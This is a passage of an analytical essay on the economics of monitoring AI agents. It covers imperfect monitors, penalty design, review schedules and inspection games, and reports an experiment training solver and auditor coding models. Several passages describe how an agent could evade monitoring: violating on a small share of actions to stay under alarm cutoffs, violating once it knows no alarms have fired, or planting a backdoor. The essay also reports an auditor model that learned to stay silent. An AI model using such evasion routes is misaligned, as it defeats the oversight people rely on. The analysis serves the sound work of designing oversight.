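The agency rent is the amount the overseer pays beyond the cost of the work because the action is hidden. The rent is 0.25*c* for A and 1.25*c* for B, so an overseer with B pays more than twice what the work costs. It equals what a violating agent would collect on average because the monitor misses some violations. A monitor that caught every violation would leave no rent, even if it raised false alarms on half of all harmless actions. With that many false alarms, the bonus would have to be 2*c*.

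The rent exists only because the overseer can't charge the agent. If the agent could pay 1.25*c* up front for the chance of B's bonus, its average profit would fall to zero and it would still prefer to comply. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, a paper on paying people who label training data, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the general result that the overseer does as well with a noisy monitor as with a perfect one if the worker is risk-neutral and payments are unrestricted.

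Without an entry fee, an overseer can still reduce the rent by being strict. If B's threshold is low enough to catch 95% of violations, it also flags 64% of harmless actions, on the bell-curve assumption. The bonus rises to 3.2*c*, but a compliant agent gets it only 36% of the time, so the rent falls from 1.25*c* to 0.16*c*. This works only if the overseer can afford large bonuses and the agent doesn't mind an income that depends mostly on luck.

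### Several observations of one choice

Suppose the agent chooses once whether to violate throughout or comply throughout, and the monitor then gives *n* verdicts. The overseer decides in advance which patterns of alarms will trigger the loss *L*. The agent complies if its total gain from violating, *g*, is at most *L* times the amount by which violating raises the probability of the loss.

To maximize this difference, the overseer should include exactly the patterns that are more likely under violation than under compliance. The difference is then the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of signals. For one verdict, TV is *t* − *f*. For three verdicts from B, any pattern with at least one alarm qualifies. A violating agent produces such a pattern with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% and a compliant agent does so with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%, so TV is 0.60.

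| Independent observations | TV with A | TV with B | Alarms that trigger the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 1 or more |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1 or more |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 2 or more |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.88 | 3 or more |
| 20 | nearly 1 | 0.97 | 6 or more |

TV can never exceed 1, so no number of observations will deter an agent whose total gain is larger than the loss *L*. More observations can at best make a weak monitor as good as a perfect one, which couldn't deter that agent either.

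The total gain may also grow with the number of violations. Suppose each of three violations is worth 0.5*L*. If the overseer imposes a loss of *L* for each alarm, B fails to deter them because it deters gains of only up to 0.40*L* per violation. If the overseer instead imposes a single loss of 3*L* after any alarm in the three actions, B deters a total gain of up to 1.81*L*, which exceeds the 1.5*L* available. The combined penalty also deters just one or two violations. But it raises a compliant agent's expected loss from 0.3*L* to 0.81*L*, and it works only if the agent doesn't learn of an alarm until the end. An agent that knew it had already incurred the full loss would have no reason to comply on the remaining actions.

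A standard result in information theory, Pinsker's inequality, gives a quick lower limit on the number of observations. It says that TV is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the average evidence per observation defined earlier. KL adds up across independent observations, so after *n* of them

*g*/*L* ≤ TV ≤ √(*n* × KL/2)

Squaring and rearranging gives

*n* ≥ 2(*g*/*L*)²/KL

Here *g* is again the gain from violating throughout. Doubling the loss *L* therefore divides the minimum number of observations by four. For B, whose KL divergence is 0.51, the limit implies that deterring a gain of 0.6*L* takes at least 1.4 observations, which means two, while the true requirement is three. The limit is much too optimistic for gains close to *L*. It gives four observations for a gain of 0.9*L*, but B needs twelve. It is more useful for showing when a monitor is far too weak to deter a violation. At the rates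 measured for auto mode on tasks with unclear permission, deterring a gain of 0.5*L* would take at least 2,400 independent observations.

### What the penalty should depend on

Cutting off at a number of alarms is a special case of a more general rule. Holmstrom's 1979 paper showed that payment should depend on a signal only if it says something about the agent's action that the other signals do not. This is now called the informativeness principle. To see why, let *P*ᶜ(*x*) and *P*ᵛ(*x*) be the probabilities of a record *x* under compliance and violation, and give each record the score

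*z*(*x*) = 1 − *P*ᵛ(*x*)/*P*ᶜ(*x*)

The agent's incentive to comply is its expected utility from complying minus its expected utility from not complying. This difference equals the average, under compliance, of the utility from each payment multiplied by the record's *z*. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (Li and Yang, 2018) describes *z* as the only part of the performance data that gives the agent incentives. Paying differently for two records with the same *z* exposes the agent to risk without benefiting the overseer. For example, if the monitor's errors are independent, the order of the alarms should not affect the penalty.

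An alarm has a *z* of −79 from A and −4 from B, and silence has a *z* of 0.80 and 0.44. The overseer therefore needs much larger differences in pay to create the same incentive with B, which is expensive if the agent is risk-averse. Li and Yang work through a case in which the agent's utility is the square root of its pay and pay can't be negative. Applying their formula to a single verdict gives an expected payment of (1 − *f*)/(*t* − *f*)² times what the overseer would pay if it could see the action. That is 1.6 times with A and 5.6 times with B, compared with 1.25 and 2.25 for a risk-neutral agent.

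They also consider an overseer who must pay to process the data and so wants only a few ratings, such as "satisfactory" and "unsatisfactory". The best way to assign ratings is to rank the records by *z* and divide them at cutoffs. A monitor that reduces a long log to a few grades can therefore keep most of the log's value for incentives, provided it assigns the grades by likelihood ratio.

### Rare, extreme penalties

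If the overseer can make *L* as large as it likes, even a poor monitor can come close to the ideal. Becker noticed that, for risk-neutral offenders, halving the probability of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences the same and saves money on police and courts, so the cheapest policy is a tiny probability of an enormous punishment. Similarly, an overseer with monitor A could check only 1% of actions and impose a loss of 127*g* instead of 1.27*g*, and a compliant agent's expected loss would still be 0.013*g*. Becker thought that real offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, which in his model means they like risk. For such offenders, it is better to stop well short of an enormous but rare punishment.

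James Mirrlees found a stronger version that also reduces the burden of compliance. His overseer raises the threshold instead of checking less often, as Becker's does, so that only the most damning signals lead to punishment. If the scores for violations and harmless actions both follow bell curves, *t*/*f* grows without limit as the threshold rises, so the burden *g*/(*t*/*f* − 1) shrinks towards zero. With monitor B, the burden falls as follows.

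| B's false alarm rate | Detection rate | Loss needed | Compliant agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2.5*g* | 0.25*g* |
| 1% | 15% | 7.2*g* | 0.072*g* |
| 0.1% | 3.5% | 29*g* | 0.029*g* |
| 0.01% | 0.74% | 137*g* | 0.014*g* |

In the last row, B misses more than 99% of violations but still deters them, and a compliant agent loses only slightly more than it does under A at A's usual threshold. The argument also works for risk-averse agents if one measures *g* and *L* in utility, as long as harsher penalties can reduce utility without limit.

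A cap on *L* prevents this. If the agent can lose at most 10*g*, *t* − *f* must be at least 0.1, so the overseer can't go as far as the third row and the burden can't fall below about 0.06*g*. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, impose a minimum wage in their model to rule out what they call "shoot the agent" arguments. The minimum can be arbitrarily low, but once it is fixed, the overseer can't keep raising the penalty to make up for punishing less often. An AI agent's losses are presumably capped too, since an overseer can't take away more permissions than the agent has.

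Mirrlees's argument also requires scores that can become arbitrarily convincing. A monitor that answers only yes or no has a fixed *t*/*f*, so with A's verdicts alone the burden stays at 0.013*g* however large *L* is. The last row of the table also assumes that the bell curve holds at the far extremes.

### Two-level or linear pay

If penalties are capped, the overseer has to collect more observations to approach the ideal. Frick and colleagues study how quickly the extra cost of not seeing the action disappears as the number of signals *n* grows. In their model, a risk-averse agent chooses one action from a finite list, and the overseer then sees *n* independent signals of that action.

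They find that under the best possible contract the extra cost shrinks roughly like e^(−*n* × KL), where KL is measured for the cheaper action that is hardest to distinguish from the intended one. In the long run, each additional observation divides the extra cost by about 24 with A and by 1.7 with B. A contract with only two levels of pay, such as a salary with a fixed bonus, achieves the same rate. Under linear pay, which deducts a fixed amount for every alarm, the extra cost shrinks much more slowly, like 1/*n*.

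A risk-averse agent has to be compensated for variation in its pay. Under linear pay, a compliant agent's income varies with every false alarm, and the variance of an average of *n* verdicts falls in proportion to 1/*n*. Under two-level pay, its income varies only if it fails the whole test, and the probability of that falls exponentially with *n*.

To achieve the best rate, the overseer must be lenient. With twenty observations from B, withholding the bonus after six or more alarms gives the largest TV. A compliant agent then loses the bonus 1.1% of the time, and a violating agent keeps it 2% of the time. If the overseer instead waits for nine alarms, close to a violating agent's average of ten, a violating agent keeps the bonus 25% of the time, so the bonus must be about 30% larger. But a compliant agent loses it only 0.006% of the time, and the variance of its utility falls by a factor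 of about 100.

Leniency is less attractive if the overseer can only withhold rewards and so has to leave the agent a rent. A violating agent's chance of passing the test then also costs the overseer money, because that chance creates the rent. Frick and colleagues show that the best cutoff in this case treats the two kinds of error equally, which for B means six alarms in twenty. Convergence is still exponential but slower, so both A and B need four to five times as many observations for the same improvement.

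What the overseer can do to the agent also affects which monitor is better. Frick and colleagues compare a monitor with A's error rates to its mirror image, which catches 99% of violations and flags 20% of harmless actions. For both, *t* − *f* is 0.79. With plenty of data and a low enough minimum wage, A is better, because its KL is 3.2, compared with 1.5 for the mirror image. But an overseer who has a single verdict and can only withhold a bonus from a risk-neutral agent should prefer the mirror image, because it reduces the rent from 0.25*c* to 0.013*c*.

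Liu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about contracts. In their model, a company pays a person to label which of two chatbot responses is better, and the worker can choose any level of care from 0 to 1. The company checks *n* labels, and each is more likely to pass if the worker takes more care. The extra cost now shrinks like 1/*n* under linear pay and only like 1/√(*n* log *n*) under two-level pay. They prove that no contract can beat the 1/*n* rate. To halve the extra cost, the company has to check about twice as many labels under linear pay and nearly four times as many under two-level pay.

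Both results can be right because one agent chooses from a finite list of actions and the other chooses a continuous level of care. On a finite list, even the lower-effort action that most resembles the intended one produces noticeably different signals, so its KL is above zero. When care is continuous, the worker can always take slightly less. The KL between two nearly equal levels of care is nearly zero, so there is no exponential rate. Frick and colleagues had pointed out that their method would fail in the continuous case and left it open.

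In the continuous case, a bonus rewards a little more care only if that care changes the worker's chance of passing. With many checks, it does so noticeably only in a band about 1/√*n* wide around the cutoff. A worker far above the cutoff would pass anyway and can take less care. To keep the worker careful, the company must set the cutoff so close to the desired level of care that even a worker who meets that level fails fairly often, and the resulting variation in pay is expensive. Linear pay, by contrast, rewards extra care equally at every level.

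A coding agent can face both yes-or-no choices, such as whether to leak a particular password, and choices of degree, such as how thoroughly to test a change. An agent that can violate on any share of its actions is closer to the second case. Under the lenient contract for B, such an agent could violate on five of the twenty actions instead of all of them. It would set off about four alarms on average and have only about a 0.5% chance of reaching the cutoff of nine, so it would keep a quarter of the gain at almost no risk. Lowering the cutoff to six would help, but an agent could respond by violating less often. A fixed deduction *D* for each alarm avoids this problem, because every violation raises the expected deduction by (*t* − *f*)*D*, regardless of how many others there are.

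## How do monitor accuracy and patience trade off over time?

An overseer who uses the same agent for months can penalise it by taking away future access. The loss *L* then depends on how much the agent values the future, which economists describe with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the weight the agent puts on the next period relative to the current one. If a period of access is worth 1 today and δ = 0.9, access next period is worth 0.9, access the period after is worth 0.81, and all future periods together are worth 9. The risk of losing access for unrelated reasons also lowers δ, so an agent with a 10% chance of being replaced each period has a δ of at most 0.9.

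Suppose the agent takes one action per period, access is worth 1 per period, and a violation brings an extra *g*. The overseer ends access permanently at the first alarm. A compliant agent survives each period with probability 1 − *f*, so its access is worth 1/[1 − δ(1 − *f*)] in total. Violating once raises the chance of losing the future part by *t* − *f*, so the agent complies only if

*g* ≤ δ(*t* − *f*)/[1 − δ(1 − *f*)]

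At δ = 0.9, monitor A deters violations worth up to 6.5 periods of access to the agent, and monitor B deters those worth up to 1.9. At δ = 0.99, the limits are 39 and 3.6. Patience raises A's limit much more because B's false alarms end even a compliant agent's access after ten periods on average, which leaves the agent little future access to lose. B's limit never exceeds 4, however patient the agent is.

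### A bound on every scheme

An overseer could use gentler rules, such as short suspensions or rewards for a clean record. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) suggests that some such rule will work if the agent is patient enough. The paper showed that a fixed imperfect monitor can support nearly any mutually beneficial arrangement as δ approaches 1, provided its signals distinguish between different deviations. The theorem doesn't establish how much patience a given monitor requires.

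Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, supply a limit that covers every scheme:

average gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance]

The left side is the largest gain per period that the scheme can deter, averaged over the whole relationship. Payoff variance measures how much the agent's per-period payoff varies when it behaves as intended. Detectability is the χ² divergence (chi-squared), which compares the probability of each signal under violation with its probability under compliance. For each signal, one squares the difference between the two probabilities and divides by the probability under compliance, then adds up the results. A monitor that either raises an alarm or stays silent has

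χ² = (*t* − *f*)²/*f* + (*t* − *f*)²/(1 − *f*) = (*t* − *f*)²/[*f*(1 − *f*)]

which is about 63 for A and 1.8 for B. The table gives the bound in standard deviations of the agent's per-period payoff, again assuming that measured error rates would hold for an agent that chooses whether to violate.

| Monitor | χ² | Bound at δ = 0.9 | Bound at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's rates | 171 | 39 | 130 |
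| Monitor A | 63 | 24 | 79 |
| Monitor B | 1.8 | 4.0 | 13 |
| Paid testers approving commands (*f* assumed) | 0.39 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| Auditors of AI research | 0.18 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Invented monitor with *t* = 11%, *f* = 10% | 0.0011 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

With the last monitor, an overseer can deter almost nothing at δ = 0.9. Patience can make up for inaccuracy, but the agent must be far more patient. To match A's bound at δ = 0.9, where the future is worth 9 periods, an overseer with B needs an agent whose future is worth about 320 periods (δ ≈ 0.997). With the last monitor, the agent's future would have to be worth about half a million periods.

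The χ² formula also puts much more weight on false alarms than *t* − *f* does. Swapping A's miss and false-alarm rates gives a monitor with *t* = 99% and *f* = 20%. This monitor deters the same gain as A when the agent chooses only once and the loss is fixed, but its χ² is only 3.9, so its bound in a long relationship is a quarter of A's.

### Why the bound holds

Suppose the agent's future is worth *D* more after silence than after an alarm. A violation lowers the expected value of that future by (*t* − *f*)*D*. For a compliant agent, false alarms make the value vary, with a standard deviation of √[*f*(1 − *f*)] × *D*. Dividing the expected loss by this standard deviation gives √χ², the amount of deterrence per standard deviation of variation in the agent's future. For monitors with more than two signals, Sugaya and Wolitzky use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that no scheme can exceed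 √χ².

The value of the agent's future can vary only if its payoffs in later periods vary. Deterring a violation in each period requires additional variation, and because of discounting, all of it must show up in payoffs fairly soon. Sugaya and Wolitzky add up these amounts across periods and show that the total can't exceed what the variance of per-period payoffs allows. Rearranging this inequality gives the bound.

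The bound grows with the square root of the value of the agent's future, so when δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, that future becomes worth 11 times as much but the bound rises only 3.3 times. An overseer could make most of the agent's future depend on one period's verdict and deter a very large gain in that period, but the verdicts in other periods would then have little influence. Earlier bounds were derived for one moment at a time, so they grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ) and were much weaker for patient agents.

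### Reading the bound in lost access

A bound of 24 standard deviations sounds generous, but the standard deviation is itself small if a compliant agent nearly always has access. Let *s* be the share of the value of uninterrupted access that a compliant agent loses to false alarms. The agent can neither gain from violating nor be caught while it is shut out, and allowing for this simplifies the bound to

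*g* ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × χ² × *s*]

or, turned around, *s* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ × *g*²/χ². To deter a violation worth one period of access at δ = 0.9, any scheme must cost a compliant agent at least 0.2% of the value of its access with A and 6% with B. With the monitor that has *t* = 11% and *f* = 10%, the formula gives 100 times the value of all its access, so no scheme works.

For A, ending access at the first alarm comes close to the bound. At δ = 0.9, a compliant agent loses 8% of the value of its access under this rule, which deters gains of up to 6.5. No scheme with the same loss can deter gains above 6.8. For B, the rule deters gains of up to 1.9, and the bound is 2.8.

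### What the bound assumes and when it is tight

Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that every signal can occur whatever the agent does. This excludes a monitor that never raises a false alarm, whose χ² would be infinite. Their bound covers all Nash equilibria, in which nobody gains by deviating alone, and holds whether or not the agent sees the monitor's verdicts. As in the other principal-agent models, the agent can't change *t* or *f*.

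They also prove a partial converse. When δ is close to 1 and each observation reveals little, the outcome depends on the ratio of χ² to 1 − δ. If the ratio is small enough, the agent behaves almost as if it had no future. Cooperation becomes possible when the ratio is large enough, provided that everyone sees the signals and each participant's action generates its own independent signal. In this sense the bound is tight "up to constant factors", but those factors can be large. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, reaching 90% of the payoff from full cooperation requires a ratio of at least 2, while their construction needs a ratio of about 340.

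The converse also requires that no signal be too rare relative to 1 − δ. For example, a monitor that catches 1% of violations and flags one harmless action in 100,000 has a χ² of about 10, nearly six times B's. But at δ = 0.9, even a permanent ban after an alarm deters gains of only 0.09 periods of access, because the agent is unlikely to set off an alarm while it still cares about the consequences.

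### The cost of waiting for evidence

More observations always helped in the calculations with a single choice and no discounting. When the agent discounts the future, waiting for them also weakens the penalty. Suppose the agent takes its whole gain at once, for example by planting a backdoor, and the monitor then has one independent chance per period to notice it. After *n* periods, the overseer imposes the loss *L* if the pattern of alarms is more likely under violation than under compliance. Let *t*ₙ and *f*ₙ be the probabilities of such a pattern with and without a violation. The agent complies only if

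*g* ≤ δⁿ(*t*ₙ − *f*ₙ)*L*

For monitor B, the largest gain that this deters is as follows.

| Periods before the loss | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36*L* | 0.40*L* |
| 2 | 0.45*L* | 0.55*L* |
| 3 | 0.44*L* | 0.59*L* |
| 5 | 0.43*L* | 0.70*L* |
| 13 | 0.23*L* | 0.81*L* |
| 20 | 0.12*L* | 0.79*L* |

The best wait is two periods at δ = 0.9 and 13 at δ = 0.99. After 20 periods the evidence from B is nearly conclusive, but an agent with δ = 0.9 discounts the loss to an eighth of its face value. The monitor's effectiveness depends on how many observations it makes before the agent stops caring about the loss, so running it more often on the same backdoor would help if its errors were independent each time.

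### Review blocks

When an agent is patient, an overseer can collect evidence and review it periodically. The economists Ariel Rubinstein, Menahem Yaari and Roy Radner developed this idea, called a review strategy, between 1979 and 1985. The overseer pools signals over a block of roughly 1/(1 − δ) periods, where δ is the agent's discount factor, and penalises the agent only if the number of good signals falls below a cutoff (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025, *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*).

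To see the benefit, take monitor B with δ = 0.99 and a violation worth one period of access. If the overseer responds to each alarm separately, a suspension of three or four periods is just long enough to deter the violation. A compliant agent then loses 25% of the value of its access to false alarms. This is the minimum burden *g*/(*t*/*f* − 1) from the one-period model, and greater patience doesn't reduce it, because a more patient agent responds to the same suspension in the same way and suffers false alarms just as often.

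Suppose the overseer reviews the agent every 50 periods and suspends it for 135 periods if the monitor raised nine or more alarms. A compliant agent fails 5.8% of reviews and loses about 6% of the value of its access. An agent that violates throughout fails almost every review. A single violation raises the chance of failing by only 2.4 percentage points, so the suspension has to be long. The general bound would allow a loss as low as 0.6%, but no review of this simple kind comes close to that.

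Like the combined penalty for three violations described earlier, this scheme works only if the agent learns nothing about its alarms until the end. An agent that knew it had no alarms with five periods left, for example, could safely violate in all five. A monitor that blocks commands before they run can't support this kind of review, because the agent learns of an alarm from each refusal. The review requires a monitor that examines actions after they run, and such a monitor can't stop irreversible harm.

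### When to tell the agent about its alarms

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes the effects of making the parties more patient, shortening the period for which each action is fixed, and reporting accumulated information sooner. With perfect monitoring, all three changes are equivalent. With imperfect monitoring, greater patience always increases the possibilities for cooperation, but the other two changes always reduce them when the parties are already patient. Faster reporting gives the parties more occasions to adjust their behaviour in response to new information, and the incentives must deter cheating on each one.

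One remedy is to make the monitor's alarms rare and convincing. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2023) studies an overseer who can choose any monitor, at a cost that rises with its precision. If the agent must work throughout, the best monitor combines weak signals until the evidence is strong enough to justify immediate dismissal. Until then, the agent learns only that it has not been dismissed. In Wong's model, making both parties twice as patient leaves neither better off, because the overseer's best response is to monitor half as fast. The folk theorem's conclusion that patience solves the problem depends on the monitor staying the same.

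Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2025 paper examines how much secrecy helps in general, comparing signals that everyone sees with signals that only the overseer sees. When each party has a finite list of actions and the signals are public, the unavoidable loss shrinks roughly like √(1 − δ). Keeping the signals secret can improve on this by at most a factor of √(−ln(1 − δ)), apart from constants, which is 2.1 at δ = 0.99 and 3.0 at δ = 0.9999. In a standard model of an employer and a risk-averse worker whose effort and pay can vary continuously, the loss shrinks faster, like 1 − δ, and for a patient worker it is nearly the same with and without secrecy.

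These gains are much smaller than the improvement from 25% to 6% in the review example because the overseer has different ways to reward and punish the agent. An employer can promise higher future pay after a good signal and lower pay after a bad one, leaving the average unchanged. This wastes little, so secrecy has little benefit. An overseer who can only suspend access destroys something useful with every false alarm, so secrecy matters more. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that the earlier papers that found large benefits from secrecy, including the one by Abreu and colleagues, studied settings where such pay adjustments were impossible. Secrecy is also valuable in a one-off project that pays out only at the end. AI agents probably resemble these exceptions more than they resemble the salaried worker, since it is unclear what an overseer could pay them.

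These results also warrant caution because they describe how fast losses shrink as δ approaches 1. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge in an earlier version of the work, *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* (2023), that the constants they omit might matter more when δ is not very close to 1.

### Many agents under one monitor

An overseer may run thousands of agents and see only a summary, such as a daily count of alarms. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents*, measure such a summary by its channel capacity *C*, the most information it can carry about what all the agents did. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, however many agents it covers. With *N* agents, the average gain that any scheme can deter is at most proportional to

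√[δ/(1 − δ) × *C*/*N*]

The information per agent, *C*/*N*, replaces detectability in the earlier bound. If the same summary covers a hundred times as many agents, the bound falls to a tenth of its previous value. The result requires some independent noise in each agent's outcome, and the bound can be very loose. Suppose δ = 0.99 and every possible outcome for an agent has at least a 10% chance whatever the agent does. The bound then rules out using a single yes-or-no signal to deter gains as large as the whole range of an agent's payoffs only when the signal covers more than about 27,000 agents.

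Checking a random sample avoids the problem, because the information grows with the number of agents checked. If the overseer picks *M* of the *N* agents each period and sees exactly what happened with each, cooperation is possible once *M*/*N* is large compared with (1 − δ) × ln *N*. Checking a fixed percentage of agents is therefore nearly enough, however many there are. But, as in Becker's argument, the penalty for failing a check must be *N*/*M* times as large.

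Penalising the whole group works far worse. Suppose 100 agents each take one action under monitor B, and the overseer suspends all of them if there are 14 or more alarms. A compliant group is suspended 12% of the time, and one agent's violation raises that chance by only about 3 percentage points. With 10,000 agents and a cutoff that keeps false suspensions at 12%, one violation adds less than 0.3 points. Raising the cutoff to make false suspensions rarer makes a single agent's action even less likely to decide the outcome. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that for group penalties to deter anything in a long relationship, 1/(1 − δ) must grow almost exponentially with the number of agents. Large groups therefore need penalties aimed at individuals.

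This assumes that agents decide separately, which may not hold for copies of one AI system. If training had led all 100 copies to violate together, B would raise about 50 alarms instead of 10, and the overseer would notice immediately from the daily count. The limit also applies to the average agent, so a few agents can be exceptions. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of one seller with many buyers, only the seller is tempted to cheat, and a single bit about the seller's behaviour is enough. If only a few agents hold permissions worth abusing, the overseer can concentrate the monitoring on them, and the size of the rest of the fleet hardly matters.

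## What if checking is costly and the overseer need not check?

The calculations so far assumed that the monitor always runs and that the overseer always acts on its alarms. A simple program can run on every command, but careful review by a person or a large model takes time or money, and the overseer can skip it. If the agent always complies, every check is wasted, so the overseer stops checking. The agent can then gain by violating, so it starts to do so. This gives the overseer a reason to check again, and the agent goes back to complying.

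No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides have to randomise. The agent breaks the rules just often enough that the overseer does equally well on average whether or not it checks, and the overseer checks just often enough that the agent does equally well on average whether or not it breaks the rules. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, trace these games to arms control problems of the 1960s and survey later uses, including auditing and environmental surveillance.

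Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the game to AI. In their model, an agent called the solver produces an answer, and a second system called the auditor decides whether to have it examined. The overseer sets the rewards of both. Suppose for now that an examination always reveals the truth. The auditor earns a catch reward if the answer was a violation and pays a false alarm cost if it was not. It also pays an audit cost either way. If the agent complies with probability *q*, a check brings the auditor on average

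(1 − *q*) × catch reward − *q* × false alarm cost − audit cost

The auditor is indifferent when this is zero, which happens when

*q* = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false alarm cost)

The agent gains *g* from a violation but loses the reward spread, the difference between its reward for passing and its reward for failing, if a check follows. It is indifferent when

checking rate = *g* / reward spread

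With a catch reward of 1, an audit cost of 0.2, a false alarm cost of 0.3, a gain of 0.2 and a spread of 1, the agent complies 0.8/1.3 = 62% of the time and the auditor checks 20% of answers. About 31% of all answers are therefore unchecked violations.

Earlier calculations took the base rate of violations as given. Here the base rate settles at 38%, where the auditor does equally well by checking or not checking. If checks took fewer resources, they would be worthwhile at a lower base rate, so the agent would have to violate less.

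### The paradox of penalties

Compliance depends only on the auditor's rewards, and the checking rate depends only on the agent's. This has an odd consequence for penalties.

| Change | Checking rate | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 62% |
| Reward spread doubled to 2 | 10% | 62% |
| Audit cost halved to 0.1 | 20% | 69% |
| Catch reward doubled to 2 | 20% | 78% |
| No false alarm cost | 20% | 80% |

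In the inspection game, doubling the penalty halves the auditor's checking and leaves compliance unchanged. Unchecked violations rise from 31% to 35% of answers. Agarwal and colleagues credit this "paradox of penalties" to George Tsebelis, who published it in 1989 and 1990. With a fixed monitor, doubling the penalty doubles the largest gain the overseer can deter, but here the auditor checks less, which cancels the extra deterrence.

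Penalties still matter up to a point. If the spread is smaller than the gain from violating, even certain detection can't deter the agent, so it always violates and the auditor always checks. Compliance rises from zero to 62% once the spread exceeds the gain, and raising the spread further doesn't increase it.

Experiments with people support about half of the paradox. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory studies by Rauhut and by Nosenzo and colleagues in which harsher punishment reduced inspection, but potential offenders also responded to the penalties, which they would not do in equilibrium. This is not very surprising, because an indifferent agent has no reason to comply 62% of the time rather than 50% or 90%. It complies at that rate in equilibrium only because any other rate would change the auditor's behaviour.

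A similar problem arises with trained AI systems. Training changes their behaviour gradually, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that such learning can circle around a mixed equilibrium without settling there. The exact percentages are therefore poor predictions. But a better-behaved agent still gives the auditor less reason to check, even if learning never settles at the equilibrium.

### When the check itself makes mistakes

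Agarwal and colleagues extend the model to examinations that can be wrong. Let *t* and *f* now be the probabilities that an examination condemns a violation and a compliant answer. A violation then raises the chance of losing the spread only by *t* − *f*, the same difference that limits deterrence with a fixed monitor, so

checking rate = *g* / [(*t* − *f*) × reward spread]

The auditor's rewards now depend on the verdict, since nobody knows the truth. It earns the catch reward whenever the examination condemns the answer, rightly or wrongly, and pays the false alarm cost whenever the examination clears it. It therefore breaks even when the share of checked answers that the examination condemns is

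*v* = (false alarm cost + audit cost) / (catch reward + false alarm cost)

which is 38% with the same numbers as before. The condemned share is *t* when the agent always violates and *f* when it always complies, so compliance settles at (*t* − *v*)/(*t* − *f*).

| Accuracy of the check | Checking rate | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20% | 62% |
| Monitor A (*t* = 80%, *f* = 1%) | 25% | 53% |
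| Monitor B (*t* = 50%, *f* = 10%) | 50% | 29% |
| A's mirror image (*t* = 99%, *f* = 20%) | 25% | 77% |

Misses lower compliance, because when checks find fewer of the violations, violations must become more common before the auditor gains from checking. False alarms raise compliance, because the auditor also collects the catch reward for wrongful accusations and so has a reason to keep checking an agent that mostly complies. This is why A's mirror image produces more compliance than a perfect check.

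If *f* exceeds *v*, the auditor gains by checking even when the agent never violates. In equilibrium, the agent then always complies, the auditor always checks, and the auditor earns catch rewards only for false accusations. An overseer with monitor A could produce this outcome by raising the catch reward from 1 to about 50. Agarwal and colleagues consider it undesirable when checks are expensive, because the auditor checks every answer.

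Honest mistakes also give the auditor a reason to check. Suppose the agent does the opposite of what it intends 10% of the time. The auditor then has violations to find even when the agent always means to comply, and a catch reward of about 5.3 is enough to keep it checking every answer. But the agent's incentive to comply is weaker because its choice has less influence on what happens, so the penalty has to be a quarter larger to compensate.

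### A training experiment

Agarwal and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model, in the two roles. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote a Python solution or abstained. The auditor read the code and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. The violation here is submitting wrong code, which the paper calls hallucination.

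Training ran for 80 rounds, each with 75 updates to the solver followed by 75 to the auditor. After each round, a controller picked one of eight reward tables for the next, favouring those that had recently given the overseer the best results. The overseer's own scale gave 1 for correct code, 0.5 for a bug the auditor caught, 0.1 for abstaining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for an undetected bug. For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues trained two solver–auditor pairs with a fixed reward table and one solver without an auditor, using the same total number of updates. They tested all of them on 200 new problems, with eight attempts at each.

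| Training | Attempts with wrong code submitted |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Pair, fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Pair, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Pair, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52% below that of the best comparison run. Much of the improvement came from abstaining, so the rate of wrong code is a poor measure by itself. In another run, Agarwal and colleagues gave a solver without an auditor a small reward for abstaining. It submitted wrong code in only 1% of attempts because it abstained in 97.5% of them. The solver trained with changing rewards abstained more selectively. When the researchers forced it to answer every problem, it failed 86% of those on which it would have abstained, compared with 58% of all problems.

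The results were more mixed on 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. The solver submitted wrong code on 57% of them, compared with 84% for the pair with fixed right-or-wrong rewards, but it solved fewer problems than that pair's solver. It did worse than the untrained model on the overseer's scale because it abstained so often.

One of the failed runs looks like an example of the inspection game. Under the default rewards, the auditor almost stopped checking, and partway through training it was staying silent 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had become more competent, which left the auditor with too little reason to check. That can't be the full explanation, because this solver still submitted wrong code in about 60% of attempts on new problems. The penalties could also explain the silence. The auditor lost 0.15 for a test that missed a bug and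 2 for an invalid test, but nothing for staying silent about a bug. An auditor that rarely manages to write a bug-revealing test therefore does best by staying silent, however reliable the solver is.

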